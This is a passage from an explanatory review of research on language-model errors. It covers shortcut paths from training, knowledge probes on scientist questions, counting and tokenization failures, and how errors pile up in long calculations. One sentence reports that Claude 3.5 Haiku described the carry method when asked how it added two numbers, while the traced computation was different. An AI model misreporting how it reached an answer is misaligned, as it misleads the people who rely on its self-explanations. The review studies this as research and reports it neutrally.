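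The theorem assumes most of what it seems to explain. The second part of its first assumption is that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two keys, and another assumption is that it does not change the relative weight of the tasks. If the wording cannot favour "car wash" over "50 metres", only the training frequencies decide between them, and the model follows the more frequent path. So the theorem derives what happens when a model ignores the details of a prompt, but it does not show that models ignore them, or why. The proof also drops a correction for how tasks are distributed within each key, and this correction could reverse the result if the shortcut is only slightly more frequent.

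Hu and colleagues defend the assumption only for cases where the two keys rarely occurred together in training, so the model had no chance to learn which matters more. If they did occur together, the model can use the context and may avoid the error. This would fit what Marina Danilevsky of IBM remarked, that the car-wash question stopped working as a test once it had circulated online, although memorising the answer would have the same effect.

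An appendix contains a more useful version, in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of any path by up to a factor B. The shortcuts still have more total weight than the correct paths if they are more than B² times as frequent in training. With the ratio of 10 from the example, this is guaranteed if B is 3, because 3² is 9, but not if B is 4. The result therefore depends on how strongly a prompt can counteract a habit from training, which one could try to measure. The researchers could not, because they lacked access to the tested models' internal path weights and training text.

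### Telling ignorance from unused knowledge

The first experiment used 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles. Google's Gemini wrote a description that fitted both scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lectures and became a foreign member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten.

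A model that answers "Einstein" may lack the fact of who won the prize, or it may have the fact and fail to use it. To distinguish the two, the researchers asked "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" and the same question about Witten, each in a separate conversation. They call these questions probes, but they are unrelated to the classifiers of the same name that read a model's internal activations.

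| Model | Thinking | Wrong on the main question | Both facts right when asked separately | Wrong on the main question when both facts were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.90% | 76.34% | 18.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.22% | 86.26% | 2.62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.23% | 59.52% | 34.46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.56% | 79.28% | 6.04% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.50% | 97.13% | 2.01% |
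| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.15% | 97.74% | 2.59% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.76% | 85.54% | 7.91% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.26% | 87.04% | 6.25% |

With low thinking, Claude got both facts right in 61 per cent of the cases where it then chose the wrong scientist. No model got both facts wrong in more than 5.5 per cent of its errors. Hu and colleagues conclude that many of the errors are not caused by missing facts.

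That is probably right, but the probes understate how often the models don't know the facts. In the remaining errors, which make up 20 to 59 per cent of the total depending on the model and setting, the model got exactly one of the two facts wrong. The probes are also yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed at random would get both right a quarter of the time. Guessing matters less for Gemini, which got both facts right on over 97 per cent of the questions and still made most of its few errors on those questions.

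More thinking greatly reduced errors for Claude and DeepSeek, but only slightly for GPT-5.2 and not at all for Gemini. Giving the models the profiles of both scientists worked much better. They then made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.38 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that a familiar association overrides the wording. The question included the words "never received the Nobel Prize" both with and without the profiles, and the models followed them once they had the profiles to compare. The errors without the profiles came from failing to recall the right facts when they were needed.

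A simple preference for familiar names does not explain the errors either. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3 per cent of the questions, judged by the page views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. But every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 with high thinking was wrong on 8.2 per cent of them and 13.5 per cent of the others.

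Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is a link between a particular person and a particular prize, university or job. They did not measure how often such links occur in training text, so this central part of their theory remains untested. A simpler explanation is that models have read more about famous people and are therefore better at ruling them out. Evidence from all eight settings supports this: when a model got only one of the two facts right, it was more likely to choose the wrong scientist if it missed the fact that ruled that scientist out.

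### Everyday choices and irrelevant details

For the second experiment, the researchers started from a database of human word associations and had GPT write everyday situations in which the obvious choice is wrong. In one of the 500 questions, someone has to document a road toll for payroll. Payroll scans receipts, while the toll agency needs the original for a refund, so payroll should get a copy. At least one model chose the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6 per cent of the questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning, 36.4 per cent. On 211 of the questions, at least one of the four models gave a wrong answer.

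These results support the override account better than the scientist questions do, because the decisive information is in the prompt and takes little specialist knowledge to use. They are still not conclusive, because some of the situations are described so briefly that a person might also hesitate over them. The clearest test would be to ask each question again without the tempting detail and see how much the error rate falls.

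*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made that kind of comparison earlier, with arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took school-level word problems and added a remark that had no bearing on the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The added remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent, though by much less for o1-preview. In school problems, a remark like "but five of them" often calls for subtraction, so a familiar pattern is a plausible cause. A model might also have treated the remark as relevant because someone had included it.

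The 2024 models are out of date, and Gemini's 3.6 per cent suggests that a tempting detail now misleads the best models much less often. Hu and colleagues also say that their experiments do not cover facts that a model invents because it never learned them, or failures to say "I don't know". They therefore do not claim that the key-task model explains made-up answers about Kalai's birthday.

### Path reuse and path compression

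Outsiders cannot check what was common in a commercial model's training data. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, avoided this by training small models from scratch on artificial data. They drew a network of ten points, with one-way links between some of them. Each question listed some of the links and asked for a route from one point to another using only those links.

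Early in training, the model often produced routes with links that existed in the full network but were missing from the list in the question. The researchers call this path reuse. The model had learned the network before it learned to use only the listed links. Later in training, it began to follow the lists. When it was trained on only 0.1 per cent of the available examples, however, it kept using unlisted links even as its loss fell.

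In a second set of experiments, the model had no list and had to recall routes from memory. A different error appeared late in training. If the real route goes from David to John to Kim, a model might skip John and go straight from David to Kim, a link that does not exist. Dai and colleagues call this path compression, and attribute it to routes that occur so often in training that the model collapses several steps into one.

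The researchers present path reuse and path compression as a unified explanation of reasoning hallucinations. Under the strict definition of a common cause, however, these are two causes, because path reuse comes from too little training and path compression appears after a lot of it. Longer training reduces path reuse but can bring on path compression. The experiments give firm evidence that learned links can override a prompt, since the researchers knew exactly what the model had been trained on. It is uncertain how far this finding carries over from a ten-point network to a chat assistant.

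### Do models only retrieve patterns?

Some critics draw a broader conclusion from results like these, that models produce both right and wrong answers by retrieving familiar patterns. Their best argument starts from the ciphers. Anyone who decodes a shift of 13 by following the rule can also decode a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded shifts of 13 about half the time but almost never decoded shifts of 12, so its successes with 13 probably did not come from the rule. A right answer to a familiar question is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the task. A wrong answer doesn't need a special fault to explain it either, because the same retrieval produces errors when the familiar pattern does not fit the question.

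Gary Marcus's claim about a single statistical process didn't explain why models fail on some questions and succeed on others. A mismatch between the familiar pattern and the question would help explain the difference. Marcus also claims that models lack world models, and a system that tracked where the car is would not leave it at home. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues in Communications of the ACM that even reasoning models like o1 can't guarantee correct answers. He would pair them with programs that can check their work. Google's AlphaProof does this by writing mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a verifier can reject faulty ones.

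The main reply is that models do build world models, but patchy ones. Charles Jin, a doctoral student at MIT, trained a language model on short programs that steer a simulated robot, along with their inputs and outputs. The model learned to write correct programs for more than 90 per cent of prompts, and a probe could read the robot's position and direction from its internal state. To check that the probe had not learned the task by itself, Jin changed the meaning of the commands. The probe did not adapt, so the information seems to have come from the model.

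Keyon Vafa of Harvard and his colleagues trained another model on taxi journeys in New York. It planned usable routes, but the street map they reconstructed from its internal state had flyovers and connections that don't exist in Manhattan. When a prompt included road closures or diversions, the model produced impossible routes. The philosopher Ben Levinstein describes such world models as rough hypotheses that work alongside shallower rules of thumb. On this view, a model could represent the car and its location but still answer the car-wash question using a rule of thumb about distance.

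The results from reasoning models are also hard to explain by retrieval alone. Second-letter acronyms are rare in any text, yet o1-preview got 99.9 per cent of them right. In the scientist experiment, there were no errors in six settings on 2,925 newly written questions when the models had the profiles. The claim that models only retrieve patterns is therefore too strong, but most of these tests support the narrower claim that models do better on familiar material.

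The dispute continues. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions evidence that reasoning models can be unreliable even when they have the algorithm they need and enough computation to run it. Such failures would be hard to blame on missing knowledge.

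## How models count and do short arithmetic

A model needs no facts from outside the prompt to count letters or add two numbers. A wrong answer must therefore come from how the model reads the prompt, what it computes, or how it turns the result into a token. Researchers have studied all three stages, mostly in models that have to answer without a written chain of thought.

The models in these studies are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and update that vector in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position by itself. After the last layer, the output step uses the vector at the final position to score every token in the vocabulary.

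### Letters and digits inside tokens

Many people blame miscounted letters on the way a model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, divides words. GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, cuts "strawberry" into st/raw/berry. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by asking eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. It marked a word wrong if any count was off. GPT-4o did best, getting 17 per cent of the words wrong. Four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got 63 to 74 per cent wrong.

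Errors correlated weakly with the number of tokens in a word (0.14 to 0.30) and much more strongly with repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72). The models usually recognised which letters a word contained but made mistakes when a letter occurred more than once. Fu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is counting, not tokenization. Their evidence weakens the tokenization explanation but doesn't rule it out. Splitting a word into more tokens leaves fewer letters hidden in each one, so the number of tokens is only a rough measure of what the splitting hides. A model might also have learned that "berry" contains an R but not that it contains two.

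Word frequency made almost no difference, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.02. But for birthdays, McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the name had a large effect.

*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), another test of the tokenization explanation, agrees with the letter-count results. It describes several changes to the characters of a word, such as inserting or swapping them, and none of the changes helped all the models. Leading models now answer the strawberry question correctly when a user asks it directly, possibly because developers have trained them on it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that small variations, such as misspelling "strawberry" with an extra R, could still cause errors in ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini in November 2025. These hand-picked examples do not give an error rate.

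For long numbers, there is much stronger evidence that tokens cause errors. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left, so a sum reaches the model like this:

830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36

The groups do not line up. The 830 stands for 830 ten-thousands, while the 118 in the answer stands for 118 hundred-thousands. Commas force the tokenizer to group the digits from the right:

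8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, gave both versions to models from March 2023, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent. Commas might have helped because they are common in written numbers, so they also tried unusual separators such as # and $, and GPT-3.5 did about as well. Putting separators at the left-to-right boundaries did not help, and neither did adding spaces to give the model more tokens. The improvement therefore probably came from the grouping itself.

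GPT-3.5 did well without commas when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added. When the answer was longer, as it is above, accuracy fell to 8.25 per cent. Apart from a few malformed answers, every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In the other problems, the number of carries made no clear difference. Singh and Strouse take the regularity of the errors as a sign of a systematic but faulty procedure, since loose matching to similar sums in the training text would probably produce more varied errors.

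The grouping effect was weaker in a later version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Other models of the time, including Llama 2 and PaLM, used a separate token for each digit, which avoids the misalignment. This cause of wrong sums therefore depends on a design choice that differs between models.

### Parallel routes to a sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns of activation that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They found two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Late in the network, the two results combine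 to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which did not match the computation they had traced.

In a design like this, a poor estimate could give 85 or 105, with the right last digit, and a fault in the last-digit route could give 94 or 96. These are predictions, because Lindsey and colleagues traced a correct answer. Their trace shows that the model computed something specific to this sum, which the popular explanation that a model "only continues text" leaves out.

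*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a larger and less orderly collection of rules in open models such as Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Individual units in the MLPs respond to simple patterns in the numbers and raise the scores of many possible answers at once. For 226 − 68, one unit might raise the score of every answer between 150 and 180, while another raises the scores of answers with a particular last digit. The model gives the right answer, 158, if enough of these units raise its score. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics. Disabling the units whose patterns matched a given problem reduced accuracy on that problem much more than disabling other units did.

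A model that uses a bag of heuristics makes an error when the rules that apply give too little support to the right answer. These errors differ from those with misaligned groups in GPT-3.5, where changing the input format fixed most of them. They also differ from errors in recalling a birthday, because no set of rules can produce a birthday.

### Counting the items in a list

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether counting errors have one cause. Seven models received the same 1,300 prompts, each asking how many items a bracketed list contained, with one whole number as the only output. The lists had 3 to 15 items and came in five kinds: common English words, rare English words, words in one foreign language, words in several languages, and random strings of letters and digits. There were 20 lists of each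 kind and length.

The models were open and had been post-trained to follow instructions. Three belonged to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The others were Google's Gemma 2 27B, OLMo 2 32B from the Allen Institute for AI, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and R1-Distill, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model. Only R1-Distill wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | Accuracy on even lengths minus odd lengths (10–15 items) | Usual wrong answers | Accuracy on common words | Accuracy on random strings |
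|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +40 points | Nearby even numbers | 70% | 92% |
| R1-Distill | +39 points | Even numbers, mostly too low | 45% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +36 points | Nearby even numbers | 58% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 27B | +24 points | Nearby even numbers, mostly too low | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +10 points | Mostly too high | 86% | 93% |
| OLMo 2 32B | +5 points (may be chance) | A few mid-sized numbers, often 11 | 30% | 45% |
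| Llama 3.1 70B | −24 points | Almost always too low | 43% | 54% |

Qwen 2.5 32B shows the preference for even numbers most clearly. With common words, it correctly counted every list of 10 items, 5 per cent of lists of 11 and 75 per cent of lists of 12. For 11 items it usually answered 12. Llama had no such preference and counted too few. Models in the same family can differ. A smaller Gemma model, with 9 billion parameters, lacked the preference for even numbers and gave the same mid-sized number for many of the longer lists.

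All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the strings had about four times as many tokens per item. This rules out the simple idea that splitting items into more tokens makes a list harder to count. It doesn't rule out every explanation based on the input, because random strings are easier to tell apart than everyday nouns, which may have helped.

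The researchers then trained a probe for each model to predict the true number of items from the vector at the position where the answer begins. When a model answered wrongly, the probe still predicted the true count in 85 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A probe trained on shuffled counts was right about 7 per cent of the time. Another probe, trained to predict the wrong number that the model was about to output, did so in only 40 to 76 per cent of the errors.

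A probe can find information that the model does not use. In the paper's examples, each common word is one token, so a probe might partly pick up the length of the prompt. A probe trained on lists of up to 10 items also never got a longer list right, and its predictions levelled off at about 10. Still, the vectors contained enough information to answer most of the questions the models got wrong. This is evidence against Marcus's explanation in this case, since he blames errors on a missing internal record of the things in question.

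In Qwen 2.5 32B, the right digit often ranked first in the middle layers but fell behind near the end. Ait Hou and colleagues tried to undo this by multiplying the output of one late MLP by −0.5, which reverses and halves its effect. On odd-length lists, this corrected 20 per cent of the errors in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25 per cent in Qwen 2.5 14B, but only 5.5 per cent in Gemma 2 27B, although Gemma also favours even numbers. An early trial on eight of Gemma's errors had suggested about 69 per cent, a figure the researchers attribute to selection bias.

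Even for Qwen, the change could do more harm than good. In a related test on Qwen 2.5 32B, it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Pushing the vectors towards those typical of the right count worked better on Gemma, but its accuracy on lists it had previously counted correctly fell from 100 to 35 per cent. The researchers also tried to predict from a model's error pattern whether reversing a late MLP would work. They expected almost no effect on Mistral Small 24B, but the reversal corrected 28 per cent of the errors.

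A much simpler change, telling the model to list the items before giving the number, raised accuracy to between 97 and 100 per cent in all three models where the researchers tried it (Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B). R1-Distill's reasoning did not have the same effect, as the model did worse than Qwen 2.5 32B and kept almost the same preference for even numbers. The researchers did not test the listing instruction on R1-Distill, so it is unclear whether its reasoning failed because the model did not go through the items one by one.

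The error patterns also seem to arise at different stages of training. The base version of Qwen 2.5 32B already did better on even lengths than on odd ones, by 47 points on common words, and the gap in the post-trained version was 77 points. The wrong answers from the base version of OLMo 2 32B were mostly small numbers, and the tendency toward mid-sized ones became clear only in the final version. Ait Hou and colleagues found no feature of the training data that accounts for either pattern.

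The preference for even numbers persisted when the researchers reworded the question and when they asked Qwen and Gemma how many arguments they would pass to a software tool, which is closer to real use. However, the study covers only one task, and all of the models date from 2024 or early 2025. The results do not show how often current assistants miscount lists, especially if they write out steps or run code.

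### Where letter counts and repeated words go wrong

Other studies from 2026 also found that a model can hold the right count and output a wrong one, but their findings differ on where the count gets lost. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to count letters. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time, and most models did little better. Without instruction training, the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models gave each of the three answers almost equally often.

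In Qwen 2.5 3B, a probe at the last token of the word recovered the number of letters more than 80 per cent of the time. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the probe's accuracy was consistently below 80 per cent, so some information had disappeared by then. The last layers caused further errors by favouring the model's habitual answer over the right one.

These probe scores may overstate how well the models represent letter counts. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) points out that a word needs to be fairly long for one letter to occur three times. In its original counting task, word length alone predicted the answer 44 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for always choosing the most common answer, and the probe beat predictions based on the word alone in only two of 16 models. After the researchers removed such shortcuts, it did so in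 14 of the 16. Datta and colleagues also chose equal numbers of words for each count, so their probe could have used length too. Length alone is unlikely to explain accuracy above 80 per cent, but it may account for some of it.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* places the failure in particular late MLPs. Given ten repetitions of "apple", Llama 3.2 1B answers 8 and Llama 3.2 3B answers 14. In each model, an MLP about nine-tenths of the way through the network makes the wrong number the leading candidate. Switching off that MLP in the 1B model did not restore the right answer. The model still answered 8 for ten words, and it answered 16 for twelve. The MLP therefore contributes to the error but is not the whole cause.

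The error also depends on what the model has to count. The 1B model counted ten copies of the digit 1 correctly. The 3B model counted the apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them, but the 1B model did not. The paper gives conflicting results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Much of the internal analysis uses only one prompt per condition, and what happened with Gemma's eight errors is a reason to be cautious about such small samples.

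A third explanation concerns the output step itself. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, argues that models store a count in a form that the output step hardly reads. The score of a digit *k* is the product of the final vector *h* with a stored vector *wₖ* for that digit. Suppose that *h* consists of a count *n* along some direction *u*, plus a remainder *r*. Then

score(k) = wₖ · h = n (wₖ · u) + wₖ · r

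If *wₖ* is at a right angle to *u*, the product wₖ · u is zero, so the count has no effect on the score. Garcia measured this alignment as a cosine, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 for vectors that point the same way. For counts, the cosine averaged at most 0.032, about what random directions would give, compared with about 0.1 for information that the model does output.

Garcia retrained only the output vectors for the digits 1 to 9 in Qwen3 8B. When the model had to choose among these nine digits, its accuracy rose from 13.7 to 60.7 per cent at counting things in a passage, and from 49.3 to 98 per cent at counting letters. In ordinary text generation, the repair for counting things in a passage gave no right answers. Retraining nine output vectors and choosing among them is also much like training a probe on the last layer. The result confirms that the last layer contains the count, but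 it is weak evidence that the output vectors caused the original error.

In ordinary generation, a small adjustment to the attention layers raised accuracy at counting things in a passage from 7.2 per cent to about 96 per cent. But adjusting the MLPs instead also gave 96 per cent, without making the right digit much easier to read out at the output step. More than one part of a model can learn to compensate for the error, so a successful repair does not show where the error began. The starting accuracy varied greatly with the prompt and the scoring method.

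One of Garcia's comparisons bears directly on whether counting and arithmetic errors share a cause. Counting accuracy fell from 24.5 to 18 per cent when the digit vectors were trained on sums such as 3 + 4 = 7, but training them on counting examples raised it to 51.5 per cent. Although both tasks end in a digit, learning to output the right digit for sums did not improve counting.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the count that a probe reads by changing that count and checking whether the answer changes. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports such a test on six open models. Shifting the internal count moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 per item shifted in three models and had no effect in the other three. Models can therefore differ in how they use the same information.

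### Could a biased output step be the shared cause?

If counting alone can fail through several mechanisms, it is harder to argue that miscounts, bad inferences and invented facts all share one. Misaligned digit groups affect the input, while Qwen's preference for even numbers appears near the end of the network. Reversing one late MLP reduces that preference in Qwen but barely changes it in Gemma. None of the studies found a single internal change that fixed counting across models without making other answers worse.

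However, listing the items first nearly eliminated the errors in three models with different error patterns. Having to answer without written steps is therefore a common cause of their miscounts in the strict sense. The internal differences do not contradict this, because each model may fail in its own way when it has to count in a single pass. This common cause does not extend to errors about facts that a model never learned, because written steps cannot supply those facts.

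A defender of the one-cause explanation could reply that the final stage is biased in every case. The right count is often present in the middle of the network, and the late layers replace it with a number the model tends to produce. McCoy and colleagues' finding that models favour probable outputs fits this. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the output vectors for 1 and 2 also have a cosine of 0.865, so a small change near the end of the network can turn one digit into the other.

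These errors plausibly share this pattern, but the evidence that they share a mechanism is poor. Datta and colleagues found that part of the information was lost before the last layers. Garcia also looked for a misaligned output step on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and found that the vectors for the answer options were already well aligned. Retraining them lowered accuracy from 70.2 to 55.6 per cent. On school-level word problems, a probe detected almost no trace of the final answer, so the output step had no correct number to read. Lindsey and colleagues traced invented facts about people to another mechanism, which responds to whether a name is familiar.

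## Errors in long calculations and chains of reasoning

Three models counted lists of up to 15 items almost perfectly once they had written out the items. Reasoning models still make mistakes on longer tasks, even when they write out every step of a method a schoolchild could follow. Some researchers blame noise that builds up over many steps, others blame a limit on what the architecture can compute, and others blame a breakdown of reasoning itself. This dispute is relevant to whether the errors have one cause because one group also attributes hallucination to the architecture's limit, and because mistakes in long reasoning can produce false statements of fact.

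### Noise that builds up past a threshold

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) attributes errors in long calculations to small inaccuracies in attention. The paper studies repetitive tasks with one right answer and a small set of tokens, such as the ten digits. To add two long numbers, for example, a model needs only one digit from each number and a carry at each step. It should ignore the other digits, but attention gives every earlier token some weight. If those weights are slightly wrong, irrelevant digits affect the result.

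The researchers compare the real model with an imaginary one that makes no mistakes. At each step, the error is the difference between the two models' final vectors. The output step picks the token whose stored vector is closest, so a small error doesn't change the token, and the model continues from a correct digit. A wrong token appears only when the error exceeds a threshold τ.

To turn this picture into a formula, they assume that the largest error in a task can point in about *q* directions, which correspond roughly to the wrong tokens the model could plausibly output. In each direction, the error's size follows a bell curve centred on zero with width σ·c, where *c* is the length of the task. The width grows in proportion to *c* because errors can add up. A long number repeats the same ten digits, so a model that gives a 7 slightly too much weight may do so at every 7. If the errors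 were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the width would grow only with the square root of *c*.

The accuracy *a* is the probability that even the largest error stays below the threshold:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here *r* is a noise rate, equal to qσ²/τ². Γ is the gamma function, an integral that extends factorials to fractions, and γ is the same integral stopped at the second value in the brackets. If *q* is 2, the formula becomes much simpler:

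a = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²))

The table compares the result when *r* is 0.0001 with that of a model that has an independent 0.46 per cent chance of an error at each step. Both have the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length of task | Accuracy with accumulating noise | Accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | almost 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
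| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

If errors are independent, accuracy falls from the first steps, whereas if noise accumulates, accuracy stays near 100 per cent until the error begins to reach the threshold, and then drops quickly. In the second case, the decline slows on very long tasks, where doubling the length divides the accuracy by about four. Raju and Netrapalli report that the formula for independent errors does not fit their data well. They also question whether errors are independent, because a model uses the same attention settings throughout a task, so a fault that affects one step is likely to affect later ones.

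### How well the formula fits

The researchers tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each length and model. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek R1, all with a chain of thought. The fitted values of *r* give a rough idea of the task length each model could handle. At length 1/√r, the formula gives an accuracy of about 60 per cent for most values of *q*, and between 55 and 73 per cent for all the fits in this table.

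| Task | Unit of length | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | items | 61 | 66 | 141 |
| Repeatedly multiplying and adding small numbers | steps | 102 | 45 | 132 |
| Choosing numbers with the largest sum, no two adjacent | items | 88 | 51 | 82 |
| Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle | moves | 62 | 34 | 115 |
| Addition by any method | digits | 16 | 16 | no fit |
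| Addition by a prescribed method | digits | 24 | 32 | 21 |
| Adding binary numbers | digits | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Multiplying a long number by 7,869 | digits | 7 | 8 | 11 |

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the model's errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. To check this, they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into digits, pair up the digits and carry. With this prompt, the formula fitted Pro as well. The formula also overestimated Flash's accuracy at reversing short lists, though this discrepancy was smaller.

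A good fit is only modest evidence for the proposed mechanism, because many processes produce a curve that starts near 100 per cent and then falls. A version of the formula in which the errors partly cancel fits about equally well, so the data do not show whether errors add up as the researchers describe. They prefer their version because its values of *q*, the number of plausible wrong answers, are easier to interpret. For Flash on the multiply-and-add task, *q* is about 14 in their version and 53 in the other, and only 19 answers are possible at each step. But on the same task *q* is about 3 for DeepSeek R1 and 1 for Pro, and the reason it should differ so much between models is not obvious.

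In their most direct test of the noise explanation, they prompted Flash to rewrite each number in a multiplication as a polynomial, so that every digit had a label for its place, such as x³ for the thousands. The labels should make it easier for attention to find the right digit. As the noise explanation predicts, Flash's noise rate fell, from 0.022 to 0.0038. This moves the 60 per cent point from about 7 digits to 16, and Flash did better than Pro with the ordinary prompt. However, the new prompt also made Flash write out many more intermediate results and included an instruction to check its conversions, and either change could have helped.

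Nobody has yet measured the supposed noise inside these models. The paper discloses that Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which develops two of the three models.

### Wrong steps and wrong inputs

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (*Faith and Fate*, 2023) gave a different explanation for similar failures. They represented each calculation as a network of steps, in which the result of one step is an input to others. Their tasks were multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing non-adjacent numbers, a task Raju and Netrapalli later reused. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time.

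Further training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems made GPT-3 almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had seen, but it failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out steps did not help with larger problems either. The problems it got right required partial calculations that had appeared more often in the training data. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match pieces of familiar calculations instead of learning a general method, which is close to the explanation based on frequent paths.

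They also compared each step the models wrote with the correct one. In a local error, the inputs to a step are right but the result is wrong. In a propagation error, the model carries out the step correctly on a wrong input. Propagation errors were usually more common, so many of the wrong numbers in a failed solution came from correct arithmetic on wrong inputs. But when GPT-3 multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its training, 82.3 per cent of its correct final answers followed at least one mistake in the steps. The model had probably memorised some of these results, or parts of them.

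Their mathematical argument is about how such mistakes spread. Let s(n) be the probability that the result is right after *n* steps, ε the chance of a new mistake at each step, and ρ the highest chance that a step turns a wrong result back into a right one. Then

s(n) ≤ (1 − ε − ρ) · s(n−1) + ρ

If ε is 1 per cent and ρ is 0.1 per cent, accuracy is at most about 39 per cent after 100 steps. As tasks get longer, this upper limit approaches ρ/(ρ + ε), or about 9 per cent. Dziri and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that ρ is much smaller than ε, because they count only recoveries that happen by luck.

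That assumption suits GPT-3, which wrote each step once and went on, better than it suits a reasoning model, which can go back and check its work. If checking raised ρ to 10 per cent, the same formula would allow an accuracy of up to 91 per cent on tasks of any length. The argument therefore does not show that all models must fail on long tasks, only that their accuracy depends heavily on whether they notice their own mistakes.

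### Can a model combine two facts?

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) opens with the question "What are the root causes of hallucinations in large language models (LLMs)?" Its answer concerns function composition, which means applying one lookup to the result of another. In an example taken from earlier research, a prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on 15 April 1771. When a user asks for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father, the model gives a wrong date because it fails to combine these two facts.

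The proof involves three people. Grace has a list of every person's father, Faye has a list of every father's birthday, and Xavier is asked for the birthday of one person's father. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can send the father's name. Faye does not know which father the question is about, so she has to send her whole list. A list of *n* entries, each with *n* possible values, takes n·log₂(n) bits.

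A single attention layer is in a similar position. Everything that it collects from Faye's part of the prompt has to fit into H·(d + 1)·p bits, where *H* is the number of attention heads (parts of the layer that work in parallel), *d* is the length of the vector that each head produces and *p* is the number of bits per value. If the list needs more room than that, the layer must sometimes be wrong. With *R* as the shortfall in bits, its error rate, averaged over all possible lists and questions, is at least

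R / (3n·log₂(n))

For example, 8 heads, vectors of length 64 and 16 bits per value give 8,320 bits. A list of 1,000 people needs about 9,966 bits, so the layer gets at least 5.5 per cent of the questions wrong. For 10,000 people the minimum error rate is 31 per cent, and this minimum never exceeds one third, however long the list.

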